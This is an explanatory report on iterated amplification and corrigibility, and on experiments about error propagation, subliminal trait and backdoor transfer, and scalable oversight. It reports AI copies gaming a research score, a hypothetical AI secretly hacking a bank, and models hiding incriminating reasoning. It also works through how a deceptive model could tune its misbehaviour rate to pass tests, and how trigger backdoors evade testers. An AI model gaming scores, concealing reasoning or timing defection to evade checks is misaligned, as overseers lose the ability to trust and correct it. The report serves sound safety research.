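Half the time, this person thinks of a question and then picks one of the N sub-questions that come up in answering it. A sub-question is therefore simpler than the original question if nobody could guess the original from it with a probability above 1/(2N). With four sub-questions, the limit is one in eight. "What does a new gas boiler cost?" is well within the limit, because it could come from thousands of questions. A question about what a particular family would regret about a particular flat probably exceeds it, so splitting it off provides little protection.

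Developers could test the basic questions directly. Christiano estimates that ten people could try about two million a year and, by looking for trouble, would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random testing would. That should make it feasible to test the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions would contain no attack, but not that 10³⁰ would contain none.

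This protection makes H less capable. A person who translates French well may not be able to explain how, so a group in which nobody sees a whole sentence will translate badly. Christiano says that after enough rounds, the group may know no French and only be able to suggest a dictionary. He calls this an impoverished overseer, able to answer only the billion most common questions. It might still learn French from outside sources, but some of those could contain attacks.

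Even if security amplification worked perfectly, it would remove only the weaknesses that A0 had copied from H. Christiano says developers would need other methods for weaknesses that come from the training process. Many of A0's strange responses to unfamiliar questions probably come from that process. Christiano also later decided that meta-execution, his method for working on messages without reading them whole, couldn't achieve security amplification by itself.

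### A hidden capability has no error rate

Suppose A0 is unusually good at persuading people, but this doesn't show in its ordinary answers. Counting mistakes won't reveal this skill, because those answers may all be correct. Voting among copies of A0 won't remove it either, because every copy has it.

Distillation may or may not pass the skill on to A1. If developers train A1 from scratch on recorded answers that don't depend on the skill, A1 is unlikely to learn it. But if A1 starts from A0's network, or from the same pretrained model, it may have the skill from the beginning.

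Reliability amplification assumes that the three agents have roughly equal ability. Christiano says that it would probably fail if each agent had a small chance of being a malicious superintelligence and was otherwise a friendly human. In a discussion between two humans and a superintelligence, the superintelligence is likely to have far more influence, even when it's wrong.

Suppose an A0 that turns adversarial can also use its hidden skill at persuasion, and so wins the vote nine times in ten. With ε at 1 percent, the formula gives the group a failure rate of about 2.7 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single copy. Sampling three copies makes it about three times as likely that at least one is adversarial, and the other two rarely outvote it.

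### More copies make a tilt more decisive

A tilt is a consistent bias in values or judgment, such as A0's leniency towards one letting agency. Unlike a plain mistake, it may never produce a clearly wrong answer.

Suppose two flats will cost the same to repair. H knows the cost for one, and A0 estimates it for the other, which belongs to the agency. A0's estimates are 2 percent too low on average, with random error that has a standard deviation of 10 percent. If that error is normally distributed, a single estimate makes the agency's flat look cheaper 58 percent of the time. This rises to 74 percent for the average of ten estimates and 98 percent for the average of a hundred. Averaging reduces the random error but not the 2 percent bias, so consulting more copies makes the recommendation more confident and more biased. A1 would then learn to prefer the agency's flat nearly every time the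 choice is close.

### Would a tilted model help to correct itself?

Christiano's main answer to this problem is that corrigibility is self-correcting, because a corrigible A0 would help H fix A0's understanding of what H wants. He compares this to a basin of attraction, a region in which every starting point leads a system towards the same end point.

Suppose $b_n$ measures how far $A_n$'s picture of what H wants is from the truth. Each round of questions and corrections closes half the gap, and distillation adds a new gap g:

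$$b_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}b_n + g$$

If A0 starts with a gap of 10, and each round halves the gap and then adds a g of 1, the gap shrinks to 6, then 4, then 3, and approaches 2. It would approach 2 from any starting point, so A0 would only need to be corrigible enough for the corrections to work. An agent that acted on its own idea of what H wants would keep the original 10 and add 1 every round. The halving is invented, and the critical question is whether the gap shrinks at all. Nobody has measured such a gap in a real system.

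*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design and fix the problems they find. A0 might readily drop its leniency towards the agency if H asked about it, but the leniency will remain if neither suspects a problem.

Another objection is that a model can drift in very many directions, and it would have to move back towards corrigibility from every one of them. In one online discussion, a commenter replied that training probably moves a model in relatively few directions, so the requirement may be less demanding than it sounds.

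Wei Dai raised a different problem in 2018, in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* H's sense of how to be helpful and keep a person in control may be like a translator's knowledge of French, which H can use only when looking at the whole situation. Breaking questions into small pieces for security could destroy that sense, and the system would then take requests too literally without noticing that they were ambiguous. Learning these skills from other people involves the same tradeoff, because showing those people large pieces risks corrupting them, but small pieces don't carry enough information.

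Dai gives the example of an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano replied that this is a failure of competence, which he thinks developers can probably avoid and which isn't severe enough to take the system out of the basin. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. This narrow sense of corrigibility makes the safety claim easier to defend, but a corrigible A0 could still do serious harm by accident. Christiano hopes the system will get better at understanding people as amplification continues.

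In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), Dai questioned whether a basin around corrigibility is enough. Dai treated H and a corrigible AI as one agent, whose values may distort what H would want on reflection. H may give too much weight to the ideology of the time, have no interest in arguments against it, or prefer advisers who agree. A corrigible A0 would help H remove its leniency towards the agency if that came from a training error, but would help H act on it if it came from H.

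Dai argues that we can conclude the whole system is safe only if we assume that H's own values also tend to correct themselves. But if they do, other approaches could benefit too, including building an AI that tries to learn human values directly and act on them. Corrigibility would then lose some of its advantage over those approaches.

One commenter replied to Dai that such a basin probably exists for people who are careful enough, though it may be very narrow in some directions. Dai doubted that people would be careful enough, since by his own generous estimate only three people were studying these questions in connection with AI. Another commenter said that the point of corrigibility is to avoid making mistaken values permanent. Dai answered that H's bad habits of thought could make them permanent anyway, whereas developers of a value-learning AI might at least inspect what it had learned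 and be alarmed.

### Good helpers can still produce a bad plan

Even if every copy were corrigible, the group might not be. Yudkowsky gives the example of a bureaucracy of decent people who carry out a plan that none of them understands. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he adds that letting them break the rules when they see fit wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know when they needed to. He compares their role to that of an immortal dog trained to operate a computer.

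Christiano answers that amplification has to avoid introducing a harmful search, one that optimizes for something the user doesn't want. *Universality and security amplification* describes two ways it could fail to do so.

Harmful patterns may spread within the group. Suppose copies pass advice to one another and keep whatever earns approval. Over many exchanges, this could favour messages that tend to get repeated, even though that was no copy's goal. Christiano thinks reliability and security amplification can probably solve this problem, because developers can apply them to groups as well as individuals.

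The group may also set up a harmful search by asking innocent-looking questions. One copy asks what the user wants and gets a description of the user's values. Another asks which behaviour is best according to that description. If the description is slightly wrong, the best-scoring behaviour may include preventing the user from correcting it. In the example of the flats, a plan that scores well on cost and journey times might leave out the damp report, because the family would reject the flat after reading it.

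In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano recommends asking what to do given one's best guess about the user's values. This makes it clear that the values are someone else's and that the guess may be wrong. Similarly, a copy should ask for a fast way to make toast and its advantages and drawbacks, rather than for the fastest way. He isn't sure that a whole tree of helpers can work like this.

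Christiano says that H must be sensible and must also recognise which kinds of search make a system incorrigible, and avoid starting them. He thinks an unusually paranoid person might manage this today, but he is mostly counting on better theory. Even an exact imitation of a kind, careful H could therefore be an unsafe part of a large system if H doesn't know which questions not to ask.

### How much can H catch?

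So far the arithmetic has left H with nothing to do except combine answers. In practice, H can reject a monthly rent of four pounds, work out a better figure or ask again. Suppose each wrong sub-answer gets past H with probability u. With ten sub-answers, one try at each and rare errors,

$$e_{n+1} \approx 10\,u\,e_n$$

Errors shrink if u is below one in ten, meaning H catches more than 90 percent of the wrong sub-answers. This applies to shared errors as well as chance ones, as long as H can recognize a wrong answer and knows how to replace it.

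H's checking will probably get worse as the questions get harder. Suppose H catches 95 percent of bad sub-answers in the first round, 90 percent in the second, 80 percent in the third and 50 percent after that. An initial error rate of 1 percent falls to 0.5 percent in the first round, stays there in the second, returns to 1 percent in the third, and rises to about 5 percent in the fourth and over 20 percent in the fifth. H's checking helps most in the early rounds, when H could have answered many of the questions alone.

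A bias is harder to catch because it rarely looks like a mistake. Suppose H bases half of a judgment on the helpers and half on independent evidence. A bias of 2 percent in A0 becomes 1 percent in A1 and 0.5 percent in A2, if training adds no new bias. If H relies on the helpers for 90 percent of the judgment, more than a third of the bias remains after nine rounds. If all the evidence comes through the helpers, the bias does not shrink, however honest H is.

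Developers can keep some of H's evidence independent of the current model. For a version of the scheme that keeps training a single model, Christiano suggested that H sometimes work without the model's help or consult an older copy. Otherwise the model could manipulate the rewards that shape it, which could encourage more manipulation. Working alone gives H a check on easy questions. An older copy helps against recent faults, but it may share any fault that goes back to A0.

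H also can't take part in millions of exchanges, so H′, the model that predicts H's part, would have to do most of the checking. If H′ misses what A0 misses, the checks will fail on the same questions where the answers are wrong.

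## What have experiments with chains of models shown?

How fast errors spread in a real chain depends on how often copies fail together and on what a student picks up from its teacher. Researchers have measured parts of this in small experiments, starting with the first test of iterated amplification in 2018.

### A program in place of a person

Christiano and colleagues tested their scheme on five puzzles with clear right answers. In one, the model was given a table that maps each of 64 items to another item, and had to find where an item ends up after following the table up to 63 times. In another, it had to find the shortest route between two points in a network.

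The program that played H knew how to split each puzzle. To follow the table 13 times, it asked the model where the item would be after 6 steps, asked where that item would be after 6 more, and then looked up one last step. If σ stands for the table, this is

$$\sigma^{13}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^{6}(\sigma^{6}(x)))$$

The single step came straight from the table, so it was always correct.

H′, the model that predicts H's part, learned to split the puzzles after seeing 6,000 to 24,000 examples, depending on the puzzle. Ordinary supervised training, which gives the model the correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification solved the same puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, although it used about twice as much computation per question. If a person took ten minutes over each split, 24,000 splits would take 4,000 hours, or two working years. According to the paper, realistic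 tasks will probably need many more examples.

Errors did pass from lower levels to higher ones. On the table puzzle, the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than the model alone was one level down, because each answer needed several correct sub-answers. The model, in turn, was less accurate than the amplified system it copied. The chain still worked, probably because the lower levels kept improving. The model kept practising easy questions, which the program could answer from the table alone, while it learned the harder ones. Developers who finish training A0 before building on it would lose this benefit.

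H′ also needed constant updating, because the model's sub-answers changed as the model improved, and H′ had to predict how the program would respond to them. A copy of H trained only once, at the start, would receive the same changing sub-answers but no new examples to learn from.

We can learn very little about the base case from this experiment. The program had no values that could be copied wrongly, and it split every puzzle correctly. In the route puzzle, it also checked whether the suggested next point was really connected, and answered with a question mark if it wasn't. The model had no pretraining, so it couldn't bring in knowledge from elsewhere. The researchers also chose the training questions so that every sub-question was reasonably likely to appear among them.

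Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. When OpenAI announced the work, Christiano and Amodei wrote that later versions would probably include feedback from actual humans.

### Models that learn from their own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) ran much longer chains, without H and without splitting any questions. They trained small language models on correct solutions to easy problems. Each model then answered slightly harder problems, and its answers became training data for the next round. The only amplification came from the model's ability to solve problems a little harder than those it had been trained on.

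This worked well on some tasks, such as adding numbers written with the last digit first. Models that started with correct sums of up to 16 digits reached 100 digits almost without error, although nobody filtered their answers. Adding numbers written in the usual order was harder. A model that started with up to 10 digits began to deteriorate after a few rounds and then collapsed. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche, in which mistakes in one round's answers cause more mistakes on the next round's longer problems.

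Wrong answers tended to be too short, so the researchers discarded any answer that was noticeably shorter than the longest in its batch. With this rule, the model was still more than 98 percent accurate on numbers of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds. The rule worked because the researchers could recognize likely mistakes by their length, which they could not do with bad advice about flats.

The researchers also used voting for multiplication. The models first learned from correct products of numbers with up to five digits. After seven rounds without filtering, a model got only 13.7 percent of products of two six-digit numbers right. For voting, the researchers trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed on it. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models averaged 31 percent accuracy individually, but 93.3 percent of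 the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both voting and the length rule, the models multiplied nine-digit numbers almost perfectly by round 31.

These voters had an advantage over copies of A0 because they came from separate training runs and often made different mistakes. The researchers could also discard problems the models disagreed on and still have plenty left to train on. Developers could do the same with training questions, but H can't discard the family's question when the helpers disagree about it.

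The most relevant test for the base case compared ten starting models, all trained on correct sums of up to 10 digits. Models that were less than 98 percent accurate on 11-digit sums did worse on both 11- and 12-digit sums the more of their own 11-digit answers they trained on. For the more accurate models, the number of their own answers they trained on made no clear difference. The researchers chose 98 percent to divide the groups, so it isn't a general threshold.

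Lee and colleagues also planted errors in the training data at round 5 or round 20 and ran five more rounds. The models tolerated some errors but failed when there were too many. They tolerated more at round 20 than at round 5, so an early error may be more dangerous than the same error later. Small, patterned errors, such as a last digit that was off by one or missing, did more damage than random numbers. A bias in A0 would be patterned too, which might make it easier for A1 to learn than scattered mistakes.

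Further rounds didn't correct old mistakes. When the researchers retested a model on problems it had previously answered wrongly, its accuracy on them fell over later rounds because its training data now included those wrong answers. The model could still do well on harder problems, as if it had learned the old mistakes as exceptions. A0's mistakes might likewise persist on a few questions while average accuracy stayed high.

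### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filters work only when something in the data looks wrong. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported what they called **subliminal learning**, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment:

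1. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal.
2. They had it continue 30,000 number sequences, removed any output that wasn't correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
3. They trained a student on these sequences. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student for its favourite animal. For comparison, they asked another student that had trained on numbers from a teacher with no instruction.

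Experiments with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model confirmed the general finding. The effect was stronger when the teacher favoured a politician than when it favoured an animal. A student of a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 percent for the comparison student.

A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If A0's bias spread like this, H could read all of A1's training data and find nothing to object to.

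The effect was uneven. Students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the comparison student did. Lists of chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers did. Ministral, a model from another developer, showed almost no effect, even though the teacher and student started from the same model.

A shared starting model therefore isn't sufficient, but it may be necessary. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the effect didn't appear when the teacher and student came from different starting models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) claims only that the effect is most consistent when both come from the same one. Developers who train A0 and A1 from the same pretrained network would meet this condition.

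In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by learning a limited adjustment to its original weights, which stay fixed. A setting called rank controls how complex the adjustment can be. Where transfer occurred, it was usually strongest at middle ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA, so their reproduction doesn't show whether the effect occurs without it.

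Nief and colleagues found that the wording around the question also mattered. One Qwen student was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with the same standard instruction at the start of every prompt. When the test prompts included that instruction, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50 percent of its answers about favourite animals. Without it, the figure was at most about 13 percent, not far above the original model's 9 percent.

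These findings make accidental transfer less likely in a chain that trains all of a model's weights on varied prompts, but they don't rule it out. Developers often use the same standard instruction in training and in use, and Nief and his co-authors mostly tested animal preferences in small open models. Cloud and colleagues had found stronger and more consistent effects using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

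A student's favourite animal is also weak evidence about its values. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that names owls may have acquired the teacher's liking for them, or may just be more inclined to mention them. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can also miss related changes. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), teachers with one preference often made related preferences more likely in their students. A tester who checked A1 only for leniency towards one letting agency might not notice that it had become lenient towards all of them.

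Some work does cover more serious traits. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that misalignment passed to a student even when the student wrote the text and the teacher only scored it. Developers therefore can't assume that a misaligned A0 is safe to use as a grader. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites evidence that students can acquire capabilities and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). So a hidden capability in A0 could reach A1 through answers that don't use it.

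Researchers have found two ways to weaken the transfer. One is to ignore, during training, the few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would produce different tokens. The transfer seems to depend on these positions, and ignoring them removes most of it. Developers would need some idea of which traits to compare before they could find these positions.

*Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) suggests that using several teachers could block hidden transfer while still passing on the intended knowledge. In its experiments, small networks learned to recognise digits from a teacher's auxiliary outputs, which carry information about the digits only indirectly. A student with one teacher reached 64.3 percent accuracy. Adding a second teacher with a different random starting point cut this to 34.8 percent, and with five teachers it was 19.8 percent.

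Developers could apply this by training several versions of A0 from different starting points and distilling A1 from all of them. These versions would also make different mistakes when used as voters. Using several versions wouldn't remove a bias that is visible in H's answers, because every version of A0 would learn it.

### Weak overseers and strong models

A chain can also pass on trust, if each model checks the next before taking its orders from nobody but H. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such checking would succeed. They had language models play four games in which a Guard tries to stop a Houdini:

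- **Mafia**: five Guards try to identify one Houdini hiding among them.
- **Debate**: two Houdinis argue opposite answers to a question, and the Guard decides who is right.
- **Backdoor Code**: the Houdini hides a harmful function in a program, and the Guard reviews the code.
- **Wargames**: the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company, the Guard plays its monitor, and another model narrates.

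From the results, the researchers gave each model Elo ratings, like those of chess players, for both roles. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and the Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

They then calculated what would happen over several steps, where a trusted Guard checks a somewhat stronger model, which becomes the Guard for a still stronger one. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances for each check.

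Suppose the game gives the Guard a 300-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and the final model is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. Checking the final model directly succeeds 36 percent of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 64 percent of the time, and both succeed 41 percent of the time. With four steps of 100 points, each check is more likely to succeed, but all four succeed only 33 percent of the time. Adding steps helps only until the extra chances to fail outweigh the easier checks. Engels and colleagues find that a single step is generally best when the game favours the Houdini.

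They used the real ratings to estimate success against a model 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game. The estimates were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. Debate's estimate is much higher than the others but only slightly above the 50 percent a judge would achieve by guessing.

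The models played only single checks, and the researchers calculated the results for a whole chain from these. They treated the checks as independent, although they acknowledge that errors in one step could make later errors more or less likely. They also assumed that a stronger model becomes a trustworthy Guard once it has passed. None of the games tests this assumption, which is close to what the inductive step has to establish.

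The results don't predict how iterated amplification would turn out, because the researchers told every Houdini to deceive the Guard. A chain that began with a faithful A0 might contain no model that tries to deceive. But the calculation also starts with a trusted Guard, so it doesn't estimate the chance that A0 is faithful.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people teaching an AI that is more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which a chat model with half a billion parameters taught a pretrained model with four billion. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

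$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model's best} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct answers, a student that gets 75 percent has recovered 0.75 of the gap. A student that copied its teacher would recover none of it.

Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and scored 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results. Their best method scored 0.97. On tasks the copies hadn't worked on, it scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse.

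Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical. But the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's usual training system. Anthropic says this may reflect the limits of an early trial, which tested one idea with a simple scoring method.

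A weak teacher's mistakes needn't limit its student, which is encouraging for iterated amplification. An A0 that estimates heating bills poorly could still help train an A1 that estimates them well, if A1 already has most of the ability from pretraining. But A1 would then be better because it departs from A0's answers, so faithful copying would no longer be a reason to trust it.

On the mathematics tasks, one of the Claude copies noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student always to choose that answer. Another copy ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the results. Anthropic caught and disqualified both attempts. A student can therefore score highly without learning anything from its teacher's judgment. Computing the score also requires correct answers, which developers won't have for the questions that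 the chain is meant to solve.

When the researchers in the study didn't give the nine copies different starting suggestions, the copies all soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Even vague suggestions helped. H could likewise give each helper a different angle on a question, though helpers with different ideas may still share an error.

A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, measured behaviour. Automated researchers looked for ways to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods reduced these problems significantly while mostly preserving general ability. The study relied on public benchmarks, so it covered only failures that people already know how to measure.

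### How close is any of this to a real chain?

The main experiments differ in where their original judgment came from, what they measured and how far they ran:

| Experiment | Starting point | What the researchers measured | Length of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A program that splits puzzles correctly | Accuracy | Continuous training, with about five levels of splitting in the table puzzle |
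| Lee and colleagues | Correct solutions to easy problems | Accuracy | Up to about 100 rounds |
| van der Weijden and colleagues | A model told to have a preference | Stated preferences | One step |
| Nief and colleagues | A model told to have a preference | Stated preferences | One step |
| Engels and colleagues | A model playing a trusted Guard | Wins against deceptive models | One step played, more calculated |
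| Anthropic | A small chat model | Share of the performance gap recovered | One step |

None of these chains began with a copy of a particular person's judgment. The experiments with long chains measured accuracy on problems with right answers, and those that measured preferences stopped after one step. How a bias in values changes over ten rounds is therefore still mostly a theoretical question. *Information-Theoretic Reliability--Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) analyses many generations of distillation mathematically. When every student starts from the same settings, the system it describes approaches a fixed balance between reliability and safety. This resembles an error rate that settles, but real models may not behave this way.

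Researchers could run a closer test with current tools. They would record one careful person's answers to a few thousand questions and train two versions of A0, one on the real answers and one on answers with a small, known bias. The person would then work with each version for several rounds, without knowing which was which, and the researchers would measure bias and accuracy after every round. If the bias shrank, that would support Christiano's hope that a chain can correct a slightly flawed start. If it persisted while accuracy rose, developers who relied on ordinary performance tests would be falsely reassured.

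## Can the first model be checked before anything is built on it?

Nobody knows whether a chain would correct flaws in A0, so developers should try to find any flaws before they train A1. This looks like the easiest check in the scheme, because A0 is meant to be no more capable than H, so H can judge its answers unaided. Nobody could do that for A10. Developers can make the check easier by starting with a small model and a narrow range of questions.

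But H has no trusted model to consult when examining A0. At every later check, H can consult copies of the previous model, such as A4 when examining A5, which are assumed trustworthy in the induction. A0 also may not be weaker than H if it comes from a powerful learner with abilities that its ordinary answers don't show.

In an older post on safety cases, Anthropic wrote that lack of capability was probably the cleanest argument that the models of the time wouldn't cause a catastrophe. A weak A0 might be safe to run for that reason, but if we built on it, Armstrong's objection to models that are nice only because they are weak would still apply.

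### Asking H the same questions

The most direct test is to give H and A0 the same new questions and compare their answers. This works well for finding common faults. If A0 wrongly favours the letting agency in one answer in ten, a few hundred comparisons should reveal it.

Rare faults are much harder to find this way. Yudkowsky estimated that the one-in-a-million case would take 7 to 14 million days of human work, though Christiano expected far fewer samples to be enough. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky also wrote that clearing even 100 people as trustworthy enough sounds like a huge demand, while Christiano replied that needing a million people wouldn't rule the scheme out.

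Besides H's answers, Yudkowsky's test needs the probability that each predictor gives to every possible message, and even short messages are too numerous to list. He also saw no obvious way to use the test on imperfect imitations. An honest but imperfect copy gives H's real answers too little probability, as a dishonest one does, so the test could reject it too. He thought that a second model, trained to tell real human answers from predicted ones, might reduce the number of samples needed. But that model would have to be at least as smart as the first, someone would have to trust it, and it would also fail with imperfect imitations. Christiano called this another tricky maths problem, and expected it to be either impossible or far easier than most of the work on alignment.

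A simpler test is to count failures. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger works out what a clean record is worth if the tests and the later questions come from the same source and the model behaves independently each time. Before testing, he treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If A0 then passes m tests, the chance that it fails at least once in n later answers is

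$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}$$

After 10,000 clean tests, the chance of at least one failure is about 9 percent over the next 1,000 answers and 99.9 percent over the next ten million. Hubinger notes that the starting assumption is pessimistic, because developers usually have some reason to expect failures to be rare. Without such a reason, a clean record is reassuring only if there are far more tests than later uses, and a chain of models would have far more uses than tests.

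The odds are much better if a single failure does no lasting damage. With 10,000 tests and 1,000 later answers, the chance of two or more failures is about 0.8 percent.

A deceptive model could choose how often to misbehave. If it behaves well with probability p each time, the chance that it passes every test and then misbehaves at least once is

$$p^m(1-p^n)$$

If a model behaves well on each answer with independent probability $p$, its chance of passing $m$ tests and then misbehaving at least once in $n$ later answers is $p^m(1 - p^n)$. This chance is highest when $p^n = m/(m + n)$. With 10,000 tests and 1,000 later answers, the maximum is only 3.5 percent. With the same number of tests and ten million later answers, it is 99 percent. These figures assume that the model can't recognise a test. If it can, it may behave perfectly in every test and still misbehave afterwards.

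### Searching for inputs that cause failure

Testers can also search for failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish tasks where only average performance matters from tasks where one failure could be a catastrophe. For the second kind, they propose finding examples that make a model fail and then training the model on them. The testers might write hundreds of questions about buildings with serious faults, including some managed by the favoured agency, and correct A0 whenever it was too lenient.

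Searching deliberately for inputs that make A0 fail finds faults much faster than random sampling, but a search that finds nothing may have been too short. If each new kind of failure takes twice as long to find as the one before, a search a thousand times longer finds only about ten more kinds. A0 will also face more situations in use than any team of testers can try.

Testers may also be unable to produce the input that triggers misbehavior. Hubinger repeats an example from Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a huge number from a public factoring challenge that nobody has solved yet. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers can't supply them. If someone publishes the factors years later, every copy of the model may start to misbehave. A simpler trigger would be any date after the end of training, though testers could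 fake that.

Christiano's suggestion is to let the tester describe an input without producing it, for instance "a question that contains the factors of RSA-2048". He calls this a pseudo-input. An overseer then estimates how likely such an input is in real use, and how likely the model is to do harm if it appears:

$$P(\text{harm}) \ge P(\text{cue}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{cue})$$

The tester looks for the description that makes this product largest. If the factors will appear in one question in ten million and the model is certain to do harm when they appear, the risk is at least one in ten million per question. But the overseer can't run the model to estimate the second probability, because nobody has the input, so the estimate has to come from understanding how the model works.

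Hubinger adds that a model might be honest only because it hasn't thought about its situation for long enough, and might become deceptive if it had more time or information. An A0 like this could pass every test on its own, then become deceptive when amplification gives its copies notes, helpers and time.

### Seeing why A0 chose an answer

Christiano calls the missing understanding **informed oversight**, meaning the overseer can find out all the information the model has about how good its proposed action is. This is less than a full account of how the model works, but more than H gets by reading its answers.

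An overseer can lack this knowledge even when it is smarter than the model. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a weak agent A that proposes an action y, and a stronger agent B that gives the action a score B(y). The action's true value is U(y). Rewarding A for high scores leads it towards valuable actions only if B(y) is a good estimate of U(y) given what A knows. If A can predict where the score will be too high, it can get more reward by choosing those actions.

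If A0 has read two surveys of a flat and quotes only the one that doesn't mention damp, H sees only one figure for repairs. H may know far more about buildings than A0, but doesn't know to ask for the other survey, which would lower H's opinion of A0's answer.

A model trained purely by imitation is trained to match H's recorded answers, so its training doesn't depend on scores like these. Developers would still need informed oversight to find out what A0 had learned from the recordings. A0 could also learn to write out H's reasoning, but that text would imitate how H explains a choice, and A0 might have reached its answer differently.

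Christiano proposes training an explainer that shares weights with the model it explains, so that it can use the model's information. Training must also reward the explainer for disclosing that information. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers a model that earns one score for its action and another for how informative its explanation is. If mentioning the damp adds 2 points for information but lowers approval by 5, the model scores higher overall by leaving it out.

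OpenAI had a related problem in some of its reinforcement learning runs, where the models that award scores were accidentally given access to the written reasoning of the model in training. This could teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning while still acting on them. OpenAI found no clear damage, though it couldn't rule out effects harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

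Another possibility is to train the overseer directly. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* describes a plan for models that answer questions about other models, such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't reveal if asked. With a good overseer, H wouldn't have to examine A0 alone. But H would have to trust the overseer, so someone would need to check it first.

### Inspecting A0 while it is still learning

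A deceptive A0 may be good at hiding its deception by the time training ends. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) analyses a version of Christiano's scheme that includes inspections during training, which he calls imitative amplification plus intermittent oversight. As usual, a model M learns to imitate H working with M's help. But each time developers update the system that M imitates, H and the current model also inspect M, using attacks designed to make it fail and tools that show its internal activity. If they find deception or anything else that could be catastrophic, the developers fix the problem or change their approach.

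The inspections have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, because a deceptive model might start to hide the signs. Hubinger thinks it may be easier to verify some other property that rules deception out, and his main candidate is myopia. A myopic A0 would choose each answer by how close it is to what H would say, rather than by what the answer will cause, as a non-myopic one would. It would therefore have no reason to behave well now for the sake of an opportunity later.

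The overseer in this scheme is always at least as strong as the system that M learns to imitate. M could still become stronger than that system by finding a more efficient way to do the same work, and Hubinger says it has to if the scheme is to be practical to run. Even a stronger overseer could miss deception if hiding it is easier than detecting it.

Another problem is that M helps to inspect itself, so a deceptive M could mislead the inspection. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls this the recursion problem. Hubinger proposes inspecting M with an older version that the developers still trust. If they know roughly how many training steps it takes before a newer version could fool the older one, they can schedule inspections within that limit. When they find a fault, they search the saved versions for the point where it first appeared and retrain from just before it.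 Each inspection can halve the range, so ten are enough to search about 1,000 versions. The search works only if the fault stays in the model once it appears and the tools can detect it.

Hubinger's safeguard is therefore another induction, and its base case is an early model that isn't yet deceptive. A network with random weights meets this condition because it can't deceive anyone. But it can't help with inspections either, so H has to do the first ones with tools alone, and once training has made the model capable enough to help, its honesty is no longer obvious. A pretrained language model can help from the beginning, but the developers would have to show that pretraining hadn't already made it deceptive.

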